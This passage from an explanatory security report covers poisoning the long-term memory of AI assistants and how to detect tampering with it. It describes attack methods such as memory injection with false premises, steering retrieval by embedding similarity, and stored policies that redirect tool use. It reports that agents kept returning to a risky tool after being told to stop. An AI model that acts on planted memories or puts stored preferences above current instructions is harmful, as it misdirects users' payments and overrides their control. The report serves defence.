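After a false memory is stored, the AI still has to retrieve it at the right time. Some products load every memory into each session, which removes this obstacle. In others, retrieval depends largely on what the user asks. When Pulipaka and colleagues had a language model choose the relevant memories, it picked the false one for 90–98% of related requests. For unrelated requests, it picked false memories about behaviour 3–8% of the time and false memories about actions 13–18% of the time.

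Search by embedding was less selective. The researchers put each false memory among 40 to 60 others. False memories about behaviour turned up for 34–44% of unrelated requests when the search returned the 15 closest matches, and for 3–6% when it returned five. False memories about actions turned up for at least 98% of unrelated requests in both cases. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest this is because requests to agents resemble instructions about how to do things, even when the tasks differ.

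An attacker can improve the odds by rewording the false memory. Given n questions q₁ to qₙ that the user might ask, the attacker looks for a rewording m that keeps the meaning and has the highest average similarity to them:

(1/n) × [cos(e(m), e(q₁)) + … + cos(e(m), e(qₙ))]

Here e is an embedding model. The attacker doesn't need to see the store or the later conversation, only to guess that a bookkeeping assistant's user will eventually ask it to pay a supplier.

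A study of an earlier attack, MINJA (Memory Injection Attack), found that true records can crowd out a false one. The 2025 attack targets an agent whose memory several users share. The attacker asks ordinary questions but adds a plausible false premise, for example that one patient's data have moved to another patient's number. The agent reasons from the premise and saves the result as an example for future tasks. The attacker then repeats the question with less and less of the added text, until the agent has saved a short, plausible record that an auditor could easily miss. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* reports that over 95% of MINJA's injections succeeded, and that over 70% of its attacks succeeded on most datasets.

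*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, from January 2026, tests the attack under conditions less favourable to the attacker. The researchers attacked a hospital-records agent with 50 wordings of the false premise, all aimed at the same pair of patients and the same final question. With an empty memory, GPT-4o-mini returned the wrong patient's data in 62% of trials. With six ordinary records already in memory, two of them about the same patient, the rate fell to about 6%. It rose to 38% when the agent retrieved ten records at a time instead of three. For Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding rates were 53%, 0% and 27%. Increasing the number of poisoned questions from two to four made little difference.

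The agent ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Ordinary questions about the patient were closer to the victim's question than the attacker's longer ones were, so they ranked highest. The researchers infer that a real hospital system with millions of records would be much harder to attack.

That may be too optimistic. Only records that resemble the victim's question can displace the false one from the search results, and even a huge store may hold few of those. The joinery firm has only one true record of Harlow's account, and adding notes on fuel receipts wouldn't help displace a false one. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, false memories still came up for at least 90% of related requests when the search returned only five of 40 to 60 records.

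A few false records can make up a large share of what an agent retrieves. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) studied an agent that keeps records of completed tasks and later imitates them. They gave it 110 records, ten of which were invented successes that recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a check and marking it as passed. The agent then retrieved 48 records for twelve ordinary data-analysis requests, and 23 of them (47.9%) were false. Random selection would have retrieved about four false records. The agent combined the top three keyword matches with the top three matches by meaning, so a false record needed to rank in the top three on only one of the two.

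This result is narrow because Srivastava and He measured what the agent retrieved, not whether it then took the shortcuts, and because they wrote both the false records and the test requests. Their agent also ran code from a planted note, which is a more serious problem than a misleading memory, and that code built the whole store, including the 100 sound records.

### Use, and the whole chain

Pulipaka and colleagues report that 60–89% of the false memories agents retrieved led them to act as the attacker wanted. This range covers only agent tasks related to the false memory. For unrelated tasks, the rate was 6–17%. The paper's introduction instead describes 60–89% as the share of stored memories that agents retrieved, but the results table supports the first definition, which the abstract uses. The retrieval rate for related agent tasks was higher, at 94–98%.

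Gemini acted on the false memory most often, in 89% of related agent tasks, and Claude least often, in 60%. GPT-5.4 did so in 83%, but false memories about behaviour influenced only 42% of its related conversations. Pulipaka and colleagues think false memories work best when they look like helpful context. For example, when the owner asks to pay Harlow, a remembered account number for Harlow fits the request, so the model can use it and still appear to be doing what the owner asked.

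GPT-5.4's results for false memories about behaviour show how the stages combine. In tests with related requests, the model stored 94.0% of the false memories, the retrieval step picked 95.7% of those, and the model used 45.6% of the ones it picked:

0.940 × 0.957 × 0.456 = 0.410

Out of 100 attempts, the assistant stored 94 false memories, retrieved 90 and used 41. Most of the failures came at the last stage, so the storage rate alone greatly overstates how often the attack works.

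The table gives the rates for the whole chain across the five models in this analysis, which left out DeepSeek. All the rates are for related requests, with a language model choosing which memories to retrieve.

| Model | Behaviour | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.0% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.9% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.0% | 66.0% |

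For unrelated requests, no model exceeded 1% on behaviour or 5% on actions. All these rates apply only when the user has already given the assistant a hostile document, so they don't measure how likely an ordinary user is to be attacked.

Claude's rate was only 3% almost entirely because it refused to store false memories. It stored just three of 100 false memories about actions, but it then retrieved and acted on all three. Three cases are too few to estimate how often Claude acts on a false memory once it is stored, but they give no reason to think it would have resisted one that got into its memory another way, such as through a software flaw.

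MPBench's results can be combined in the same way. Once a false memory was in the store, it influenced a later session in 64.7% of cases on HERMES and 17.4% on OpenClaw. Multiplying the write rate by this second rate for each kind of attack, then averaging, gives about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw. HERMES puts its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. According to Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool. Loading memories automatically helps an agent with long tasks, but it also lets a false record reach the agent without being retrieved by a search.

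In tests by Torres and colleagues, agents acted on about 60% of the poisoned memories. The researchers started each trial with the agent's own memories of a simulated working week already stored, so this result doesn't depend on an empty store. They describe the 60% as the rate after retrieval, so the success rate for the whole attack may be lower.

### False memories from pictures

Some assistants also remember pictures, so an attacker can plant a false memory without any hostile text. In *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026) changed the pixels of users' pictures too slightly for a person to notice. The changes moved each picture's embedding towards that of an unrelated picture and led the model to describe the wrong content. A photograph of a meal containing an allergen could enter memory as an allergen-free meal. The researchers didn't need access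 to the target's model or its search encoder, because changes tuned on three public encoders also worked on the target.

The researchers tested five memory systems with GPT-4o. In one test, earlier conversation had already described what the picture showed, yet 61.6% of later answers resembled the attacker's chosen image. In the other, the picture introduced a new subject, and 58.4% of later answers contained the false claim. The second rate ranged from 37.5% for Mem0 to 81.3% for NGMemory. Each system's rate is a multiple of one-sixteenth, which suggests about 16 test questions per system, so the ranking is uncertain.

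This attacker also needs more access than someone who sends an email. They have to either alter the picture before it reaches the assistant, for example by compromising an image host or a software component on the user's phone, or get the assistant to save a picture from a web page they control.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on the web. When someone clicks one, the hidden text is meant to put a lasting instruction into the memory of that person's assistant. Microsoft calls the technique AI Recommendation Poisoning because its purpose is promotional.

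Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries over 60 days, according to a summary by the security vendor Aviatrix. Aviatrix also explains that the buttons use a web link to put the text into the assistant's prompt. The instruction therefore arrives as if the user had typed it, unlike one in an attached document. An assistant that trusted the user's messages might save it, even if it refused to save anything from documents.

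Aviatrix says the buttons successfully manipulate memory, but Microsoft wrote only that they attempt to. The number of prompts shows how many companies tried, but not how many assistants stored the instruction or changed a recommendation because of it.

Cisco's researchers found MemoryTrap, an attack on Claude Code's memory that has since been fixed and is not known to have been used in a crime. Idan Habler told Help Net Security that the attacker's influence reached Claude Code's persistent memory and other trusted instructions, and could shape its behaviour over time. He gave no success rate and described no victims.

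Both cases fit O'Flaherty's view that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning widely. Thirty-one companies is a small number, and the biased recommendations they wanted do less damage than a stolen payment. But their attempts show that the method is easy enough for ordinary businesses to try. A thief could use the same kind of link to plant a bank account number, and the victim might not connect the missing money with a button they clicked weeks earlier.

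## Why tampering with memory differs from breaking into the program or the model

A thief who wants the joinery firm's £3,100 could attack the assistant's program code, the model's weights, the standing instructions that the developer gives the model in every session, or the long-term memory. To change any of the first three, the thief would normally have to break in somewhere or trick someone into running an altered copy. To change the memory, the thief may only need to email an invoice, because the assistant rewrites its memory in ordinary use, partly from what strangers send it.

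### Four targets compared

| | Program code | Model weights | Standing instructions | Long-term memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who normally changes it | The software's developers | The company that trains the model | The application's developer | The assistant, its users and background processes |
| How often | At each release | At each model release | When the developer revises the application | In almost any session |
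| Known-good copy | The published release | The published weights | The developer's own copy | None for the current state, only backups of earlier ones |
| Whom a change affects | Everyone who runs that copy | Everyone who uses that copy | Every user of the application | One user, or the group that shares the store |
| Does reinstalling or patching remove it? | Yes | Yes, if the operator reloads the original weights | Yes, if the developer restores the original text | No |
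| When the effect shows | When the altered code runs | When a request touches the altered part | From the next session | When a later task retrieves the record, perhaps weeks afterwards |

Standing instructions and memories are both text, and both reach the model through its context window. They differ mainly in who writes them.

Tampering with memory can affect very few people, which makes it harder to notice. If someone altered a popular model, any of its users might spot the odd behaviour and compare copies, but only the joinery firm could notice a wrong account number in its own AI system's memory.

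The fault may be spread across several records. In their survey of memory security, Lin and colleagues point out that a cluster of slightly biased memories can shift an agent's behaviour long before any one of them would trigger a safety filter. By contrast, someone can find and replace an altered program file.

### Why memory has no single correct fingerprint

When developers publish a program or a model, they fix its exact bytes. Anyone can then compute a hash of their copy, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. If r is the release, c is a user's copy and h is the hash function, the copy passes when

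h(c) = h(r)

A mismatch could come from an attack or an interrupted download, but either way the user should discard the copy and fetch another. The user can make this check without understanding the code or the weights.

The firm has no r to compare its memory with. In June, Harlow Timber changed banks, and the last four digits in record 5 went from 2093 to 4417. An attacker who changes them from 4417 to 8802 makes the same kind of edit to the same record. Both edits change the hash and leave a well-formed record. The previous day's copy isn't a reliable standard either, because after the June change it listed an account that Harlow no longer used. The firm can't compare its memory with another firm's, because no other firm has these eight records.

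A useful check therefore has to examine the changes. In the notation introduced earlier, a session turns the memory M into M′ = (M − D) ∪ A. The check passes if the system's rules permitted every removal in D and every addition in A. This requires evidence of who or what made each write, on whose behalf, and from what content.

The assistant is an authorised writer even when it saves 8802 from a forged invoice, so knowing which program saved the record isn't enough. The owner allowed it to note suppliers' details, but not to accept new bank accounts from strangers. Lin and colleagues therefore treat the source as the central security question when a system writes a memory. They ask whether the system authenticates and authorises the source or lets outside content in as if the user had endorsed it.

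Hashes can still be used for a narrower purpose, to check whether anyone changed the store between two sessions. But this works only if the system itself doesn't change the records between sessions, and ChatGPT, for example, has a background process that does change them.

### How publishers sign models

A hash is only as trustworthy as the place where the user found it, so publishers can also sign their releases. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published a standard format for this in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a process that works roughly as follows:

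1. A signing program computes a hash of each file in the release, such as the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads.
2. It puts the files and their hashes in a list called a manifest.
3. The publisher uses a secret key to produce a digital signature for the whole manifest.
4. A user recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the publisher's public key.

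If the signature check passes, the user has the files that the expected publisher released, though the model may still be inaccurate or unsafe. If it fails, someone may have altered the model, or it may come from a different publisher. Google (2023) expected signatures to expose attacks like PoisonGPT, which involved a tampered language model, because such a model would either fail the check or carry a signature that led back to the attacker.

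Publishers and operators don't always use signing fully. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers often sign only some files, such as the weights, while people go on editing the templates and other metadata. An attacker can alter the model's behaviour through an unsigned file. Signing the entire release, and checking it when the model runs, would prevent the attack the paper describes. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but that enforcing the check on the machines that download and serve models is still manual.

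A more basic problem, identified in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026), is that the original publisher's signature doesn't cover the quantised copies people often run on their own computers. A quantised copy stores each weight with fewer bits, and is usually made by a third party. The third party could sign the copy, but that would show only who made it, not that it was faithfully derived from the original.

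Liu and Tsai asked whether an outsider could repeat a model's quantisation and get exactly the same bytes. They examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of quantised models, and none disclosed enough information to do this. All of them omitted the build environment, which includes the compiler and its arithmetic settings. By contrast, over 96% of software packages in Debian, a version of Linux, come out identical when rebuilt.

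This gap looks fixable. For four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai supplied two kinds of missing detail and reproduced seven of eight files exactly on x86 processors. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical output on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality. A quantised model can therefore have one correct fingerprint, though publishers haven't yet made it possible to check it.

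The same approach doesn't work for memory. If the owner saved every conversation and document and replayed them through the assistant to see whether the same records came out, the language model might word the records differently each time. Even a perfect replay wouldn't reveal the tampering, because the forged invoice would be among the documents and would produce the same false record again. Liu and Tsai describe a similar limit for models, where an honest conversion of malicious weights reproduces the malicious model exactly.

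Signing the whole memory store after each session doesn't help much either. The memory software would have to sign it, and the signature would be just as valid on a store that contained 8802.

### Editing a fact in the weights

A model also stores facts in its weights, and researchers can change these facts one at a time. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied prompts such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which GPT completes with "Seattle". Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), can make the model associate the Space Needle with Paris instead.

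To find where such facts are stored, the researchers added noise to the model's representation of the subject's name, which often made the answer wrong. They then restored one internal value at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. As they expected, values just before the answer mattered. So did values in the middle layers at the last part of the subject's name, where most of the effect came from components called feed-forward modules.

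ROME treats a matrix W in one of these modules as a lookup table. A vector k represents the subject, and Wk is what the table returns for it. The method searches for a vector v that would make the model answer "Paris", then replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C is a matrix that summarises the vectors that occur when the model reads ordinary text, and it helps limit the damage to other facts. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives

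Ŵk = Wk + (v − Wk) = v

so the table now returns the new value for the Space Needle. In a standard test on GPT-2 XL, 99.8% of ROME's edits produced the new answer.

The attacker has to alter a copy of the model's weights and get the victim to run it, but doesn't need the training data or the computing power to retrain the model. A ChatGPT user can't edit OpenAI's weights, but anyone can edit an open model and offer the result for download.

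ROME still works on more recent open models, but imperfectly. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that ROME planted the attacker's answer about 99% of the time in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and 87% of the time in Mistral 7B. The paper concludes that such attacks are hard to detect because the models keep most of their general abilities. But ROME scored only 41–50% on the paper's measure of how well other knowledge survives, compared with about 95% for a method that planted almost nothing. The planted facts also carried over to related questions only 54–58% of the time.

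One reason may be that the old fact is still in the model. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, trained a single "mask" that switches off selected weights in an edited layer. Switching off 10–15% of that layer's weights reversed 68–82% of ROME edits that were not used to train the mask. They conclude that ROME amplifies a signal for the new answer, which drowns out the old answer without erasing it.

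Anyone who still has the published weights can reload them, but investigators can recover the original answer even without them. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) split an edited matrix into components and removed the strongest ones, where they expected the planted fact to dominate. This restored the original answer for up to 94% of edits in GPT-2 XL, but at most 63% in Qwen2.5 7B. In separate tests, they trained part of the model to work out the planted answer from the edited matrix, which it did in 88–99% of cases.

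An overwritten memory record leaves nothing comparable to work with, unless the system keeps a history or a backup.

Weights are also a poor target for this thief. The model's training is unlikely to have included Harlow's bank account, so the thief would have to plant a new association in a copy of the model that many other customers might share. That association would disappear when the provider moved to a new model, but the firm's memory would carry over.

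### Flipping bits in memory chips

Model signing checks files, but a running model uses a copy of its weights in the computer's working memory. An attacker can alter that copy without changing the signed file. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that current checks cover the model but not the full environment it runs in.

One way to do this is Rowhammer, an attack on the physical chips. The attacker reads certain rows of memory cells so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring rows, until some bits there flip. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to do this on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models, and they produced eight flips on an NVIDIA A6000. A single flip in the exponent of one weight can make its value enormous, and this reduced the accuracy of five image-recognition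 models by 56–80%.

The attacker needs no administrator rights, but must be able to run their own code on the GPU that holds the victim's model, for example on a GPU shared by several cloud customers. They must also get the victim's data placed on memory cells they know will flip. GPUHammer also required the operator to have turned off error correction, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair a single flipped bit.

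NVIDIA recommended turning error correction on, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this was not enough. Its attack concentrates more of its reads on the rows next to the target. With error correction off, it caused about 14,300 flips per bank of memory on an A6000, compared with two for GPUHammer. With error correction on, it still caused an average of one uncorrectable error an hour, each of which disables the GPU until someone resets it. The attack could also give an ordinary user administrator access.

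NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026) told its security contacts that GPUThor has no CVE number, so an operator who follows only CVE listings would miss it.

GPUHammer damages a model but doesn't let the attacker choose what the model gets wrong. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) came closer to planting a belief. With three to 14 bit flips, they made three language models name the wrong first US president and the wrong highest mountain. This attack requires a copy of the model's weights, to calculate which bits to flip, and access to the machine that runs the model. *Invisible Hands* (2025) describes a bit-flip attack designed to work without knowledge of the weights.

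The *TFL* experiments targeted only these two questions and flipped bits in ordinary computer memory, not on a GPU. Plausible errors were also much easier to plant than arbitrary ones. It took four flips to make Qwen3-8B answer both questions with plausible wrong names, but 32 to make it give unrelated names, and those 32 did more damage to its other answers. A thief trying to plant an arbitrary account number would probably face the harder task.

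Bit flips also disappear when the operator reloads the model from its file, whereas a false memory survives a restart.

### Where the distinction breaks down

Saved agent state can run as code when the software loads it, as Porat's attack on LangGraph demonstrated. The comparison so far leaves out this case because it treats memory as passive data that the program and the model read.

Memory can also resemble weights. Lin and colleagues describe MemT-1.0, a system that stores what it remembers in a matrix of numbers and updates that matrix while its trained weights stay fixed. An investigator can't open such a memory and look for 8802, and to correct a fact would need evidence linking particular updates to what the system later recalls.

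More commonly, memory acts as instructions. The agent HERMES loads its memory into the system prompt, so anyone who can get text into that memory can write part of the agent's standing instructions. The developer can't remove that text by restoring the original prompt. In an interview with Help Net Security, Cisco's Idan Habler described agent memory as a "persistent retrieval and instruction layer" and recommended keeping the system prompt separate from anything users control.

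In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how far a memory can direct an agent's actions. They define a memory control-flow attack as one in which a stored policy, such as "always use Tool X", later changes which tools the agent uses or in what order. Such a policy might make the bookkeeping assistant send payments before asking the owner. The attack counts as successful only if the stored policy changes what the agent does in a later, harmless task.

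Their testing framework, MEMFLOW, works in three steps:

1. It sends the agent an ordinary message that gets the policy into memory.
2. It clears the conversation, so that only memory can carry the policy into the next session.
3. It gives the agent a harmless task and records every tool the agent calls.

The researchers took 36 tools from each of two frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and made a safe and a risky version of each tool. They told the agents to prefer the safe version and labelled the risky one as harmful. The agents ran on GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

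With the malicious policy in memory, the agents chose the risky tool in 97–100% of trials. In a separate test, they broke a required order of steps in 53–69%. With an empty memory or harmless memories, they never did either. When the researchers told the agents to stop using the risky tool, every agent returned to it in later tasks. Adding 100 harmless records to the malicious one reduced the attack's success rate only slightly, to 92–100%. When the system summarised conversations before saving them, the policy got into memory in only 61–64% of trials, but it worked in all of those trials.

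The system prompt gave the attacker one advantage by telling the agents to put stored preferences ahead of default guidelines. Without that sentence, the success rate was still 94–100%.

It is also debatable whether the agents were at fault. Some users do want a particular tool, and memory exists partly to let agents respect such preferences. The agents had no way to tell that this preference came from an attacker. Much of the failure therefore happened when the system accepted the record. This excuse is weaker in the correction test, where the agents reverted to the stored preference even though a current instruction contradicted it.

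### The objection that this is ordinary data security

A security engineer might say that none of this is new. A bank's customer database also changes all day and has no published correct version, and banks protect it with permissions, logs, backups and second checks. Fraudsters sent forged invoices to human clerks long before AI assistants existed. On this view, the firm should protect its assistant's memory the same way it would protect a list of suppliers.

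For false facts, the objection is mostly right. If record 5 lists the account ending in 8802, a conventional payment program that relied on that record would also send the money to the thief. The remedy is conventional too. Someone phones Harlow on a number the firm already has and asks about the new account.

The objection is weaker when the record contains a command. In a conventional payment program, a programmer has decided in advance that the account field only identifies an account. If someone types "skip the owner's approval" into it, the program rejects the entry or fails to find the account. A language model receives rules, records and requests as text in the same context window, and determines as it runs which to act on. Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, which guarantees that a database won't treat a value as an instruction. Developers can label a memory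 as information only, but the model may still follow a command in it.

*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers, argues that agents undermine several assumptions of conventional security. An agent assembles its plan from whatever it reads, so developers can't fully specify acceptable behaviour in advance or rule out unsafe behaviour by testing before release. Authority also becomes less clear as it passes from the user through the model and its memory to the tools. The review compares an agent to an only partly trusted human delegate, and recommends limiting what the agent can do and preparing to recover from its mistakes.

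Xu and colleagues tested whether agents could keep facts and commands apart if developers made the difference explicit. They put system rules in one store and user preferences in another. In another version, they also told the agents that system rules always take priority. The table gives the share of trials in which agents still chose the risky tool.

| Framework and model | One store | Two stores | Two stores and a priority rule |
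|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, GPT-5 mini | 100% | 88.9% | 8.3% |
| LangChain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2% | 50.0% | 2.8% |
| LangChain, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 63.9% |
| LlamaIndex, GPT-5 mini | 97.2% | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| LlamaIndex, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 94.4% | 58.3% |
| LlamaIndex, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Using separate stores alone usually made little difference. The priority rule helped a great deal in some cases, but Gemini ignored it completely in one framework, and Claude's failure rate was about 20 times higher in LlamaIndex than in LangChain. Most often, an agent failed by treating a strongly worded preference as a rule, even with both the actual rule and the preference in its context. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but models follow the priority rule too inconsistently to provide the kind of guarantee a database offers.

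This gives the firm a reason to keep some things out of the assistant's memory. Record 2, which requires the owner's approval for payments above £2,000, is a command. If the payment software enforced that limit in its own code, the rule would have a known-good copy, and nothing the model read could lead it to waive the rule. Harlow's account number, by contrast, has to change whenever Harlow changes banks, so the firm needs a way to find out who changed it and on what evidence.

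## Detecting changed records with hashes, signatures and logs

The joinery firm can find out whether anyone has altered its assistant's memory records since the memory software last wrote them, even though it has no published correct version to compare them with. The techniques below are decades older than AI assistants, and each stops an attack that gets past the one before it. In the examples, the attacker has broken into the database that holds the eight records, perhaps with a stolen password, and the memory software works correctly.

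### Hashes and signatures

Memory software can store a hash beside each record. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns text of any length into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that give the same result. If a disk fault turned 4417 into 4457, record 5 would no longer match its stored hash. But an attacker who changes 4417 to 8802 can also compute and save a new hash, because computing a hash requires no secret.

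The software therefore needs a secret key stored outside the database. One option is an HMAC, a hash with a secret key mixed in, which only someone with that key can compute or check. The other is a digital signature, which anyone with the public key can check. An HMAC is enough if the same program writes and reads the records. A signature is better if the firm's accountant should be able to check records but not forge them.

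*What* the software signs also matters. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, proposes signing four things together:

Σ = Sign(h(d) ‖ E(d) ‖ time ‖ author)

Here d is the record's text, h(d) its hash and E(d) its embedding, and ‖ means "joined to". The memory software checks the signature Σ before a record reaches the model and discards the record if the check fails. Because the signature covers the embedding, checking record 2 would reveal that an attacker had altered its vector to hide the approval rule from searches. But a search that no longer finds the record won't prompt that check. The signature should also cover the record's number and its owner. Otherwise an attacker could copy a genuine signed record into another place or another customer's store.

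Signing each record doesn't reveal deletions or replays. If an attacker deletes record 2, the signatures on the other records are still valid. In a replay, the attacker replaces a record with an older version that has a valid signature. For example, before June the software signed a version of record 5 that listed the account ending in 2093, and an attacker with a copy of that version can put it back. The time in the signature isn't enough to detect this, because a correct record, such as record 1 on the financial year, may be even older. The checker has to know whether a newer version of record 5 exists.

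### A chain of changes

A hash chain is a log in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

entryᵢ = (changeᵢ, h(entryᵢ₋₁))

The firm's log has nine entries, one for each of the eight original records and one for the June change to record 5. If the attacker alters entry 5, its hash no longer matches the hash stored in entry 6. Correcting entry 6 breaks the match with entry 7, and so on. Removing an entry from the middle also leaves a mismatch. If the memory software signs every entry, the attacker can't rebuild the rest of the chain. An auditor can then replay the changes from the beginning and compare the result with the store. The comparison would show that record 2 was missing.

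The chain is weakest at its end. No entry follows entry 9, so the attacker can delete it and put 2093 back in record 5. The remaining eight entries form a valid chain that agrees with the store. The attacker could remove any number of recent entries in the same way.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured this weakness in a log of agents' actions. They generated logs of 10,000 synthetic events, tampered with them at ten positions, and added one layer of protection at a time. The table shows the share of positions where each version detected the tampering. A fork is a second history that splits off from the original, allowing someone to show different versions to different people.

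| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | All layers, with roots published elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing or deleting an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain's 90% detection rate means it caught tampering at nine out of ten positions and missed it at the last event in the log. This rate doesn't estimate how many real attacks a chain would catch, since an attacker who knew of the weakness would target the end. The next layer caught the missed cases because it had already sealed the hashes of each batch of 100 events, but that helps only if the attacker hasn't rewritten the sealed hashes as well. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting a shortened log after a break-in requires a copy outside the compromised machine.

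### Checking one record with a Merkle tree

A chain is also slow to use. To confirm the current value of record 5, the checker has to read the log to the end, in case a later entry changes it. A Merkle tree allows a much shorter check:

```
                       root
               /                  \
          N1234                    N5678
         /     \                  /     \
      N12       N34            N56       N78
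     /   \     /   \          /   \     /   \
    L1   L2   L3   L4        L5   L6   L7   L8
```

Each value in the bottom row is the hash of one record, so L5 = h(record 5). Each value above is the hash of the two values beneath it, so N56 = h(L5 ‖ L6). If the attacker changes 4417 to 8802 and someone recomputes the tree, the values marked with an asterisk come out differently:

```
                       root*
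               /                  \
          N1234                    N5678*
         /     \                  /     \
      N12       N34            N56*      N78
     /   \     /   \          /   \     /   \
    L1   L2   L3   L4        L5*  L6   L7   L8
```

Only four of the 15 hashes change, but one of them is the root. A checker who has the correct root can therefore test record 5 without seeing any other record. The store supplies the record and three hashes, L6, N78 and N1234. The checker then does the following:

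1. Computes L5 from the record.
2. Combines L5 with L6 to get N56.
3. Combines N56 with N78 to get N5678.
4. Combines N1234 with N5678, and compares the result with the root.

The attacker can supply false values for the three hashes, but finding values that lead to the correct root is as hard as breaking the hash function. Checking a record takes one hash for each level below the root, or log₂ n hashes for n records. Checking one of eight records therefore takes three hashes, and checking one of 1,048,576 takes 20, which total 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

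This test also catches the replayed version of record 5, because 2093 gives a different L5. It catches a deletion if the software requests record 2 and the store can't return a record that fits that place in the tree. But the test depends on keeping the root away from the store, for example on the owner's phone or with a separate service. An attacker who finds the root in the same database can replace it along with the record.

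Whoever holds the root also needs to know which updates to accept. When Harlow Timber changed banks, the memory software had to recompute four hashes and send out a new root. A stranger who used a route without authentication, such as those in OpenMemory, would change records through the memory software, which would then update the root. The tree would therefore not reveal the change, although it would reveal one made by bypassing the software.

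### Restoring the whole store to an earlier state

Suppose the database also contains a copy of the root, and the attacker restores everything from a backup made in May. The records, signatures, chain and root will all be out of date but still match one another.

Rewinding an agent can restore used permissions as well as old facts. *ACRFence* (2026), which proposes a defence against such attacks, gives the example of an employee whose manager approves the deletion of one customer's data. The agent uses its single-use permission to delete the data. The employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval, when it still had the permission, and directs it to delete a different customer's data. Only comparing the approvals with the actions would reveal the discrepancy. Similarly, someone could rewind the bookkeeping assistant to just after the owner approved the £3,100 payment and make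 it pay again. There is little research on this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found only 27 that included any rollback mechanism, and *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a study of rollback attacks on agents, notes that earlier work had not analysed their security comprehensively.

One remedy is a counter that can only increase, as in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025), a design for cloud applications. After each write, the system raises the counter and uses a key to seal the new root together with the new count. If the firm's counter goes up by one for every write, the store from May has a seal with the number 8, while the counter now stands at 9. The system rejects the old seal, and the attacker can't make a new one without the key. The design also allows legitimate restores. If the owner wants the May records back, the system issues a new root with the number 10, so even an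 insider who abuses this function leaves evidence.

The counter has to be stored where the attacker can't reset it. *Opal* (Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026), a design for private AI memory, keeps it on the user's device, along with a secret key. Opal processes records inside an enclave, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's operator can't read. The records are stored on an ordinary disk outside the enclave, so the enclave alone doesn't prevent rollback. With the counter, Opal detects an old or altered disk on every request.

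Opal's enclave saves its working state only periodically, so Kaviani and colleagues guarantee freshness after a crash only up to the provider's last checkpoint. If the system crashed soon after Harlow's change of bank, the June update could disappear without an attack. The counter also requires the user's device to submit every item. If the provider collected the user's email itself, as many products do, Opal would need another way to establish freshness.

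Another remedy is anchoring, which means publishing the root somewhere the attacker can't alter it. The Agent Flight Recorder closes a batch after every 100 events or so, computes its Merkle root Mₜ, and links it to the previous batch:

Rₜ = h(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

It then publishes the 32-byte Rₜ on a public blockchain. In the tests, this was the only layer that detected forks, because each branch of a forked log is valid on its own. Events since the last anchor remain exposed. At one event a second, that window is 100 seconds for batches of 100 and about 17 minutes for batches of 1,000.

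From measured usage and assumed fees, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum. Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. That delay is much shorter than the time a model takes to answer.

A small firm wouldn't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain on storage nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits, and that a public blockchain becomes worthwhile when parties to a dispute haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust. The joinery firm could send its accountant the latest root every evening.

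### Records that the search leaves out

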